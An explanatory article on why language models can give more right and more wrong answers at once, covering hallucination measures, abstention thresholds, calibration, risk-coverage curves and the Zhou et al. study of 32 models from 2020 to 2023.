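# Why language models can give more right answers and more wrong answers at the same time

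## What can a model do with a question it may not be able to answer?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and people use these chatbots to look up dates, dosages, court rulings or the version of a software library that introduced a feature. The model can give a right answer, give a wrong one, or say that it does not have the answer. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination.

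Measurements do not always support that. On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published results for Claude Fable 5.1, a new model from Anthropic. Fable 5.1 correctly answered 67.2% of a set of hard factual questions, the highest share the company had measured, compared with 65.4% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. But when Fable 5.1 did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 72.6% of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5.

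Wrong answers rose from about 22.0% of all questions to about 23.8% with the newer model, and right answers also rose by 1.8 percentage points. Both increases came from a drop in the share of questions that the model declined or answered only in part, from about 12.6% to 9.0%.

In July, *Opus 5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) had reported a similar pattern in another Anthropic model. But the pattern doesn't always hold. A week after the Fable 5.1 results, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) described an OpenAI model that became more accurate while guessing much less often.

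### Outcomes and measures

*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes three outcomes for questions with a single right answer: a correct answer, an incorrect answer and an abstention. An abstention is any response that gives no answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for missing information.

Some benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, add a fourth grade for partial answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is accurate but too coarse, so it counts as partial.

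Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 70 correctly (C), 18 incorrectly (I) and 2 partially (P), and abstains on 10 (A). Five common measures give very different impressions of this record.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / (C + I + P + A) | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| Error rate | I / (C + I + P + A) | 18 / 100 = 18% |
| Conditional error rate | I / (I + P + A) | 18 / 30 = 60% |
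| Accuracy among attempted questions | C / (C + I) | 70 / 88 = 79.5% |
| Net score | 100 × (C − I) / (C + I + P + A) | 100 × 52 / 100 = 52 |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, so a wrong answer and an abstention affect it equally. The error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The conditional error rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained.

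Accuracy among attempted questions is the closest measure of how likely an answer is to be right, which is what a user wants to know after receiving one. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call it "correct given attempted" in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Their formula does not include partial answers. Counting the two partial answers in the table as attempts would lower the figure from 79.5% to 77.8%.

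The net score is based on a proposal in the same paper by Wei and colleagues, who suggested giving one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and minus *p* points for an incorrect answer, where *p* depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of nine points, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right, and no model they tested did. Jackson and colleagues set the penalty at one point and called the result the Omniscience Index, which Artificial Analysis has since renamed the Net Score. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both score about 43 on this measure, because the extra right answers and the extra wrong ones cancel out.

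Models that behave very differently can have the same net score. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, and so would a model that got half the questions right and half wrong. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested. All 36 attempted at least 42% of the questions, but this possibility is still a good reason to look at accuracy and the error rate side by side.

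### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

Reports on new models often quote a "hallucination rate", but the term has no fixed meaning. OpenAI uses it for the error rate, which divides wrong answers by all questions. Artificial Analysis, in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses it for the conditional error rate, which divides wrong answers by only the responses that were not correct. The imaginary model above therefore has a hallucination rate of 18% by OpenAI's definition and 60% by Artificial Analysis's.

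A simple formula connects the two:

error rate = conditional error rate × (1 − accuracy)

When a model's accuracy is low, its error rate and conditional error rate are close, because nearly all questions are ones it did not answer correctly. The gap widens as accuracy rises. For example, a model that answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly and gets the other five wrong has an error rate of 5% and a conditional error rate of 100%.

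The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model gives 90 correct answers and 8 wrong ones and abstains twice, while another gives 50 correct answers and 20 wrong ones and abstains 30 times. The first has the lower error rate (8% against 20%), but the second has the lower conditional error rate (40% against 80%), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Someone who will act on whatever the model returns is better off with the first. The second is much better at abstaining on questions it can't answer correctly, though it has far more of them (50 against 10).

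The same caution applies to Fable 5.1, whose conditional error rate rose by nine points while its error rate rose by less than two.

### Questions out of a model's reach

A question is out of scope for a model if the model cannot answer it correctly. Both the reason and the best available reply vary from question to question.

The most common case in the benchmarks is a question about a real fact that the model never learned. OpenAI describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of its own researchers. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. The real title is on record, so a model with a search tool could look it up, and a model without one could decline to answer.

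A model can also lack a skill. If someone asks a small model to multiply two twenty-digit numbers without a calculator, the question contains all the information needed, but the model fails because it cannot complete the calculation. Knowing a language is also a skill, and having a little of it can make declining harder. OpenAI points out that a small model that knows no Māori can simply say "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge how far to trust its own answer.

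Other questions have no answer that a model could give. Some rest on a false premise. "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has no answer because she won only two. Others leave out necessary information, as when a user asks how far a train traveled between nine o'clock and noon without giving its speed. Some ask for things that nobody knows, such as Homer's date of birth. A good reply corrects the premise, asks for the speed, or explains that no record survives. These replies all count as abstentions here because none supplies what the question literally asked for.

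Training can supply missing facts and skills, so a question that one model can't answer may be easy for its successor. But training can't make a question with a false premise answerable, such as one asking what year Curie won a prize she never won. Because some questions have no answer, OpenAI argues that accuracy on real-world questions will never reach 100%, however large or capable models become. It also holds that hallucination is avoidable in principle, because a model can always abstain.

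### Two benchmarks: SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

Much of the evidence on how models handle missing facts comes from two benchmarks. Both contain only questions with a single definite answer, so neither tests whether a model can detect a false premise or a missing detail in a question.

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). One person wrote each question and a second answered it independently. The researchers kept a question only if the two people's answers matched and at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

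Wei and colleagues ran a further check on 1,000 questions and estimated that about 3% of the set was flawed, often because a question was ambiguous or reputable sources disagreed. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a later 1,000-question version that deals with incorrect labels, duplicates and an uneven spread of topics.

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark behind the Fable figures, emphasizes professional knowledge. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 to draw 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering, and to filter out questions that were too easy or ambiguous. Models answer without search or other tools. Their instructions are to be clear if they do not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model sorts the replies into correct,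 partially correct, incorrect and not attempted.

The AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA grading guides treat hedged replies differently. One AA-Omniscience example is a question about who first proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy. The reply states that the model does not know the answer, then adds that it could have been either of two people, one of whom is correct. The guide counts this as an abstention. SimpleQA's guide marks a false suggestion as incorrect even when the model hedges it, so the same reply would probably count there as an error. Differences of a few points between the benchmarks may come from rules like these.

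In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original question set with a version of 3,000 questions, dropping those that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version even though the models haven't changed, and Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing scores across the two versions. The Fable results above are from the older one. The makers of both benchmarks chose questions for their difficulty, so the error rates are also a poor guide to how often a model misleads someone with an everyday question.

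### Training, scale and confidence

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. OpenAI notes that the statements in this collection are not labeled true or false. Pretraining gives the model only examples of fluent writing, and the model learns to approximate their patterns.

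Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers show the model examples of instructions and good responses, adjust it toward replies people prefer, and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns high scores on graded tasks. Either stage can make a model more or less likely to say that it does not know.

Scaling a model means increasing its parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), its training data and the computation used to train it. Larger models generally hold more facts. Among models whose parameters are public, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose clearly with size, while the conditional error rate did not consistently fall. Successive commercial models tend to differ in both scale and post-training, and developers rarely publish the details. Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, for example, can show that the balance of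 outcomes shifted, but not how much of the shift came from size and how much from post-training.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. First, they asked models to state a percentage confidence with each answer, and the models consistently overstated their confidence. Second, they asked models the same question 100 times and checked whether more frequent answers were more likely to be right. They were, and for the best-calibrated model, OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being correct.

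A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use, for example if it is right one time in ten and gives every answer 10% confidence. Calibration also doesn't determine whether a model abstains, since it can have a reliable signal that its best guess is probably wrong and still give that guess. That depends on its abstention threshold, the minimum probability of being right at which it will answer. Raising the threshold from near zero, where the model answers almost everything, to 80% makes it decline many questions it would have got right.

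## How can right answers and wrong answers increase together?

Every question on a test ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, so the three shares add up to one:

accuracy + error rate + abstention rate = 1

The error rate rises whenever abstentions fall by more than accuracy rises. If accuracy rises by 5 points and abstentions fall by 5, the error rate stays the same. If abstentions fall by 12 points instead, the error rate rises by 7. A rise in accuracy guarantees an equal drop in the error rate only if the abstention rate stays the same, as it does on a test where models answer everything. Where a benchmark grades partial answers separately, they can count as abstentions in this calculation.

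The identity doesn't explain why a model abstains less. The model may now guess more readily, or it may have learned just enough about some questions to produce a plausible answer. Before looking for either cause, it is worth checking that the number of errors has increased, because the conditional error rate can rise even when it hasn't.

### A higher rate with no new errors

The formula linking the error rate to the conditional error rate comes from splitting one fraction into two. If a model answers C questions out of N correctly and I incorrectly, then

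I / N = I / (N − C) × (N − C) / N

The first factor on the right is the conditional error rate, and the second is 1 − accuracy, which shrinks as accuracy improves. Total errors therefore rise only if the conditional error rate grows by a larger factor than the one by which 1 − accuracy shrinks.

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly, and abstains on 30. Its successor learns 20 of the facts on which the old model abstained, and nothing else changes, so it gives 60 right answers and 30 wrong ones and abstains on 10. The conditional error rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly, rises from 30/60 (50%) to 30/40 (75%). Yet the successor makes no new errors, and its answers deserve more trust, since accuracy among attempted questions rises from 57% to 67%. If the successor had instead learned 20 facts that the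 old model got wrong, it would also have given 60 right answers, but the conditional error rate would have fallen to 10/40 (25%).

In this example, the break-even point is a conditional error rate of 75%. A rate of 80% would have meant 32 wrong answers, and a rate of 70% would have meant 28.

The same calculation separates the two effects in the results for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The share of questions without a right answer fell from 34.6% to 32.8%, so the conditional error rate would have risen from 63.6% to about 67.1% even if total errors had not changed. It actually rose to 72.6%, so roughly 3.5 of the nine points came from the smaller denominator and 5.5 from additional wrong answers.

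### More willingness to guess

Lowering the abstention threshold makes a model attempt more questions. If the model has a chance *p* of getting one of these added questions right, attempting it adds *p* right answers and 1 − *p* wrong ones on average, so both totals go up unless *p* is zero or one. As the threshold falls, the newly added questions bring more wrong answers for each right one. The ratio of wrong to right is one to one for questions with a 50% chance, four to one at 20%, and nineteen to one at 5%.

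OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its smaller models, tested on SimpleQA without web access. The last three rows below can be calculated from the first three.

| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention rate | 1% | 52% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | 24% | 46% |
| Conditional error rate | 99% | 33% |
| Net score | −51 | −4 |

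A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. If the two models differed only in their thresholds for answering, then o4-mini's 51 additional attempts per 100 questions produced 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones, a success rate of about 4%. The models belong to different generations, so their knowledge surely differs somewhat, but a small difference could hardly explain a 49-point gap in error rates.

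The GPT-5 system card, in which OpenAI describes the model's safety tests, also includes results for a still smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-nano. That version got 11% of the questions right and 31% wrong, and abstained on the other 58%. It gave fewer than half as many right answers as o4-mini and fewer than half as many wrong ones.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast on a different kind of test. It asked 25 models for short overviews of people, works, companies and other subjects, and first checked whether each reply matched a description of the right subject. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both passed this check 38.8% of the time. Llama described the subject wrongly 30.0% of the time and abstained 31.2% of the time, while Gemma described it wrongly 58.7% of the time and abstained 2.5% of the time.

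Robertson and colleagues take the equal pass rates as a sign of equally broad knowledge. That may slightly overstate Gemma's knowledge. A lower threshold would normally have produced some additional right answers, so either Gemma's extra attempts had almost no chance of succeeding or its knowledge was slightly narrower than Llama's. The same doubt applies to GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which Jackson and colleagues found tied at 39% accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Their conditional error rates of 81% and 64% mean they gave wrong answers to about 49% and 39% of all questions, respectively, so GPT-5 attempted more questions for the same number of right answers.

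In other cases right and wrong answers did increase together. OpenAI tested its reasoning model o3 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and found that it made more claims than the earlier o1, which increased the number of both accurate and inaccurate claims. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand the cause (quoted in Willison, 2025). A lower threshold could explain the pattern, but a model that has learned more can show it with its threshold unchanged.

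### Partial knowledge

Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that answers whenever it has a better than 50% chance of being right. Out of 100 questions, it has a 95% chance on 30 and a 5% chance on the other 70, so it answers the 30 and abstains on the rest. Its successor is also perfectly calibrated and has the same threshold, but has learned more. It has a 95% chance on 60 questions, a 60% chance on 30 and a 5% chance on 10, so it answers 90. On average, the first model gives 28.5 right answers and 1.5 wrong ones, while its successor gives 75 right answers and 15 wrong ones.

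| Outcome | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 28.5 | 75 |
| Wrong answers | 1.5 | 15 |
| Abstentions | 70 | 10 |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | 95% | 83% |
| Conditional error rate | 2% | 60% |
| Net score | 27 | 60 |

The new model makes ten times as many errors and looks worse on every measure of error, but its net score has more than doubled. Of its 15 wrong answers, 12 come from the 30 questions it had a 60% chance of getting right. The old model would have gotten nearly all 30 wrong if it had tried them, but it abstained because it was so unlikely to be right.

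For a single question, learning first adds errors and then removes them. While the model's chance of being right is below the threshold for answering, it abstains and makes no error. With a 50% threshold, it is wrong almost half the time when it first starts answering. Further learning brings the errors down toward zero. If the 30 half-learned questions in the example also reached a 95% chance of being right, the new model would give 85.5 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones. Errors would have risen from 1.5 to 15 and then fallen to 4.5.

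Partial knowledge can explain only some error rates. A calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 50% confident gets at least half of its attempted answers right, apart from chance variation. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was wrong on 75 of 99 attempts, so it was either answering below that threshold or badly overestimating its chances of being right. Fable 5.1 was wrong on about a quarter of the AA-Omniscience questions it attempted. Partial knowledge and a 50% threshold could produce that rate, but so could a lot of reckless guessing averaged with many easy questions, and we can't tell which from the overall totals.

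### The curve of error against coverage

To tell them apart, we need to know what each model would do at other thresholds. Coverage is the share of questions that a model attempts. Risk is the share of those attempts that are wrong. The error rate is coverage multiplied by risk.

To trace how risk changes with coverage, a researcher has the model answer every question and records a confidence score for each answer, such as the probability the model assigns to the answer being true. The researcher then sorts the answers from most to least confident. The error rate among the top 10% of answers is the risk at 10% coverage, the error rate among the top 20% is the risk at 20%, and so on up to 100%. Each confidence threshold gives one point on the risk-coverage curve.

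For the two imaginary models above, the curve passes through these points.

| Coverage | Risk, old model | Risk, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 65% | 17% |
| 100% | 68% | 24.5% |

With a threshold of 50%, the old model has 30% coverage and 5% risk, and the new model has 90% coverage and 17% risk. At equal coverage, the new model's risk is never higher than the old model's, and beyond 30% coverage it is far lower. Comparing only the two points at the 50% threshold would make the new model seem less reliable. Learning has moved the whole curve down, while the threshold determines where on its curve each model operates.

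*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best rule for a classifier that may reject an input but is penalized for each rejection.

The shape of a curve depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When it separates them well, risk falls steadily as the model attempts fewer questions. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 7.3% of questions at full coverage but on only 1.3% of the 30% where it was most confident. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the curve was flat, so a higher threshold would have removed the same proportion of right and wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 got 85.3% right overall but only 55.1% right on the 30% where it expressed the most confidence, so raising its threshold would make its remaining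 answers less reliable.

### What moves the curve

At a fixed coverage, a model can make fewer errors in only two ways. It can produce more right answers, or it can do a better job of choosing which answers to withhold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, turn this into an exact decomposition. Write *c* for coverage, *r*₀ for the risk when the original model answers everything, *G* for the net number of answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions attempted, and *D* for the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. Then

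risk = *r*₀ / *c* − *G* − *D* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

Say a model would get 40 out of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all. It withholds 30 answers, 24 of which would have been wrong, so 16 of the 70 answers it gives are wrong, a risk of 23%. If further training corrects a net 7 of those answers, 9 errors remain and the risk falls to 13%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters purely for accuracy, with a reward for right answers and an equal penalty for everything else. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points. When they used a confidence score to hold coverage equal before and after training, risk fell in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 points on average. The training often made the models' confidence signals less informative, most of all in Llama-3.1-8B, but the gain in accuracy usually outweighed this loss. These results come from post-training small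 models, so they do not directly measure the effect of scaling. However, scaling also gives a model more right answers and could lower the curve in the same way.

Better sorting alone can lower the curve. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left the answers of an open model, Qwen3-14B, unchanged and trained a separate component to decide which of them to release. Compared with a simpler confidence filter, this component raised coverage on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. As a share of all questions, right answers rose from about 15.6% to 26.4%, while wrong answers stayed at about 4.5%. Changing the filter's threshold could not have done this, because with a useful confidence score, a lower threshold raises both coverage and risk. On a second set of questions, the new component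 beat the filter overall but still scored below a policy of never answering.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

Published results usually show each model at only one coverage (the share of questions it answers), and coverage varies widely between models. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two models, one that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the second has higher accuracy (72% against about 5%) but also a higher error rate (8% against 0.05%). These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also get 99% right on the 5% of questions where it is most confident. A model could also lower its error rate by withholding answers at random.

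Changing the penalty for wrong answers changes how models rank. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescored the SimpleQA results of eight models from 2024. GPT-4o ranked second on accuracy, with 38.2%, but sixth when each wrong answer was penalized one point. With a two-point penalty, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first, though it had answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly and abstained on 75%. A model that never answered would have beaten all eight at either penalty. Much of the change in ranking comes from how often each model abstained, so it is weak evidence of how well each model chose when to abstain.

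It is fairer to draw each model's curve and compare risk at the same coverage, or coverage at the same risk. The second comparison suits a user who can tolerate only a limited rate of errors. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports both comparisons for two ways of scoring the confidence of one model, Qwen-7B, on science questions. One used the average probability of the words in an answer, and the other had the model check its own answer. At 80% coverage, self-checking cut risk from 36.9% to 27.1%. At 10% risk, it raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%, which made a nearly useless system fairly useful.

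Commercial chatbots often provide no confidence score, so Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, run a test twice. In the first run, the model may abstain. In the second, it must answer the questions it declined, which shows how many of them it would have got right. They use both runs to estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The estimate relies on a statistical model of how these two chances are related.

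Prompts that encouraged more or less caution greatly changed the number of right answers five open models gave, but changed the index little. The prompts mostly moved the models along their curves. Across 16 models, the index was only weakly related to accuracy, which explained about 24% of its variation, and was not strongly related to model size. A more knowledgeable model may therefore have a lower curve without being better at recognizing which of its answers are wrong.

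A threshold is a simplified description of how models decide whether to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of four small open models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

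Control improved when Moon applied the threshold outside the model, to a confidence score corrected against known answers. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the system attempted 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions and answered 71%, 82% and 89% of those correctly. But Moon had fitted the correction on the same set of questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and used it on questions of another kind, the system did worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by never answering.

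### When are more errors a fair price?

The best confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Under the scoring that Wei and colleagues proposed, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses λ points. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than λ / (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, 75% when it loses three times as many, and 90% when it loses nine times as many.

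The same scoring can be used to decide whether to replace one model with another. If both right and wrong answers increase, the change is worthwhile as long as λ is smaller than the increase in right answers divided by the increase in wrong ones. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 that ratio is about one, so the newer model is better only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good. Choosing o4-mini over gpt-5-thinking-mini adds 2 right answers and 49 wrong ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for someone brainstorming quiz answers who can check each one in seconds, but not for a nurse looking up a dose.

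Scoring an abstention as zero is also a simplification. A reply of "I don't know" has some value if it sends the user to a reliable source, so the threshold for answering should then be higher than the formula gives. It should be lower if the user has nowhere else to turn, because abstaining then harms the user.

In the example of partial knowledge, the new model gives 46.5 more right answers and 13.5 more wrong ones than the old model, so it scores higher for any penalty below about 3.4 points. With a penalty of nine points, it scores −60 and the old model scores 15. The new model scores lower because its threshold for answering suits a penalty of one point. If it answered only when its chance of being right exceeded 90%, it would give 57 right answers and 3 wrong ones and score 30, twice the old model's score.

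## What happened to errors and refusals as models grew from 2020 to 2023?

The smaller versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, often gave no usable answer to a question. By 2023, GPT-4 answered almost everything. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from those years and found that right and wrong answers had both become more common. Project leader José Hernández-Orallo told *Nature* that the models now answered almost everything, "and that means more correct, but also more incorrect" (also quoted in Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*).

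The paper's title is a stronger claim than that finding. Whether the title is fair depends on what the early models produced when they did not answer, and on what "reliable" means.

### Thirty-two models and five tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific collaboration. Their published sizes ranged from about 350 million to about 176 billion parameters. Some were "raw" models, which had only been pretrained. The others had also received post-training, such as instruction tuning or learning from human feedback.

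The questions covered five tasks. The last column below gives the percentage of people that volunteers would expect to fail at the example.

| Task | Questions | Example | Expected human failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add 24427 and 7120 | 35% |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Make a word from "ngiotuq" | 50% |
| City geography | 2,341 | Name the largest city less than 27 km from Toronto | 92% |
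| Science | 1,544 | Find the speed of light in a moving piece of glass | 72% |
| Text transformations | 730 | Extract the domain from an email address | 39% |

To put the tasks on one scale of difficulty, the researchers asked volunteers how hard sample questions seemed. For most tasks, they then picked a measurable feature that matched the volunteers' answers, such as the number of carried digits in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. Most of the volunteers were not experts, so "easy" and "hard" mean easy and hard for a general audience. On some tasks, nearly every question is hard by this standard, as the Toronto question shows.

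The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings, taken from or modeled on textbooks, exams and the internet. The models gave about 4.2 million responses in total, which were sorted by simple text-matching rules into correct, incorrect and "avoidant". Avoidant responses, which count here as abstentions, include refusals, statements of ignorance and any other text that is not an answer.

### Separating scale from post-training

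OpenAI changed both the scale and the post-training of its models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the GPT series alone can't show which change mattered. BLOOM and LLaMA-2 are more useful because their developers released several models in both raw and post-trained versions, which gives six matched pairs for BLOOM and three for LLaMA-2.

The two models in a pair have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining. BLOOM-7b and BLOOMz-7b, for example, both have about 7 billion parameters, but only BLOOMz-7b went through instruction tuning on many tasks, so any difference in their answers should come from that tuning. Comparing raw models of different sizes isolates the effect of scale. BigScience used about 315 times as much computation to pretrain the largest BLOOM model as the smallest, on nearly the same amount of text. The largest of the four raw GPT-3 models took about 490 times as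 much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

Zhou and colleagues plotted each outcome against computation, with separate trends for raw and post-trained models. They left out the post-trained GPT models, whose computation is not public. Post-trained models abstained far less than raw ones and gave many more wrong answers. As computation increased, the raw models became more accurate, but their error rate also rose considerably. The post-trained models also became more accurate with more computation, but their error rate did not fall.

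On balance, the extra right answers in the post-trained models replaced abstentions rather than errors. In the raw models, both right and wrong answers replaced abstentions.

The conditional error rate also rose sharply. Zhou and colleagues call it ultracrepidarianism, from a word for giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. As the Fable results showed, this rate can rise without any new errors when accuracy improves. That may explain part of the increase in the post-trained models, but it can't fully explain the increase in the raw models, because their total errors grew too.

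Nine pairs are a small sample, and the three LLaMA-2 pairs cover only a tenfold range of computation. The pairs also represent only two approaches to post-training, instruction tuning (BLOOMz) and human feedback with safety training (LLaMA-2). A different approach might have kept more of the abstentions.

### Abstention did not follow difficulty

Models were less accurate on harder questions, but they mostly didn't abstain more often, as they would have if they abstained when they were likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found only a few weak correlations between difficulty and abstention, for instance in the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science. In some other cases, abstention rose at first and then leveled off as questions got harder still. Yet other research from the period found that larger models were better at judging which questions they could answer.

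Abstention in the GPT series dropped steeply between the smallest GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, a 2022 model trained on human feedback. It rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and then almost disappeared with GPT-4.

Models also made errors on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty, after adjusting for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Universitat Politècnica de València's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, says there is no "safe zone" in which models work perfectly. The one near exception in the data was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

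In a second study, Zhou and colleagues tested whether people could spot the models' wrong answers. Volunteers marked each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They typically accepted between 10% and 40% of wrong answers as right, according to Engadget. They could recognize that a question was hard, but they did not reject more answers as the difficulty rose. They caught errors reliably only on easy sums and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, which can be checked mostly by comparing letters. Specialists checking answers in their own field might do better.

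Hernández-Orallo, quoted in Futurism, suggests setting a threshold so that chatbots say they don't know when a question is challenging. The study gives this idea some support, because a question's difficulty for humans predicted the models' accuracy well on nearly every task. A threshold based on difficulty could therefore remove many errors on hard questions, but it would not prevent errors on easy ones, such as two-step sums that people expect a computer to get right.

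### Were the older models more reliable?

Zhou and colleagues call a model reliable if its errors follow a pattern that people can understand and plan around. Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them for arithmetic. Later models can add numbers of 50 digits or more, which encourages people to use them as calculators, but one of them got 3913 + 92 wrong. By this definition, a model can become less reliable while giving more right answers.

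The paper's six summary indicators track the share of responses that are correct, the share that are not wrong, and how each varies with wording and difficulty. A model that produces only stray text gets a perfect score on the share that are not wrong. None of the indicators measures accuracy among attempted questions, so they don't show whether an answer from a newer model is less likely to be right, although many readers will misread the title as saying that.

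A raw model only continues a passage, so it may follow a question with another question or drift to a different subject. Zhou and colleagues report that raw models tended to produce text that could not count as an answer, and that post-trained models gave plausible wrong answers instead. Much of the abstention that disappeared was therefore a failure to respond to the question, not a sign that the model could detect questions it was unable to answer correctly.

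The results for different wordings support this. Some raw models, including the largest GPT-3, could answer easy questions only with certain wordings, while post-trained models were much less sensitive to wording. A raw model that could do a sum but didn't treat the prompt as a request got the same label as one that declined.

After post-training, abstentions that expressed ignorance became more common relative to those that were stray text. Zhou and colleagues call this trend positive but say it was inconsistent and too weak to make up for the overall drop in abstention.

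The prompts may also have contributed to the drop in abstention. Some of the text transformation prompts tell the model to generate only the requested output, which leaves a model that follows instructions closely little room to say that it can't do the task. Part of the drop could therefore have come from models getting better at following such instructions. AA-Omniscience, by contrast, explicitly invites models to admit when they don't know.

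The increase in wrong answers was still a real drawback of the newer models, because users may act on a plausible error, whereas they can see at once that stray text is useless. But the data don't show that the older models were better at recognizing their limits, since their abstentions were not concentrated on the hardest questions either.

### Critics and newer models

Science Media Centre Spain collected researchers' comments on the paper in *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Pablo Haya Coll, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, pointed out that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023 and took more than a year to publish it. Haya thought the conclusions probably extended to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which used similar methods, but not necessarily to OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When Haya tried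 some of the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, it did much better on the problems GPT-4 had failed.

Andreas Kaltenbrunner, of the Open University of Catalonia, also said the absence of o1 was perhaps the study's biggest limitation. He added that anagrams, sums and city distances are especially difficult for language models and that few people use chatbots for them. Josep Curto, of the same university, called the study rigorous but noted that it lacked expert participants and newer models. The paper's stated limitations include leaving out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. A model with a calculator could do the addition task easily.

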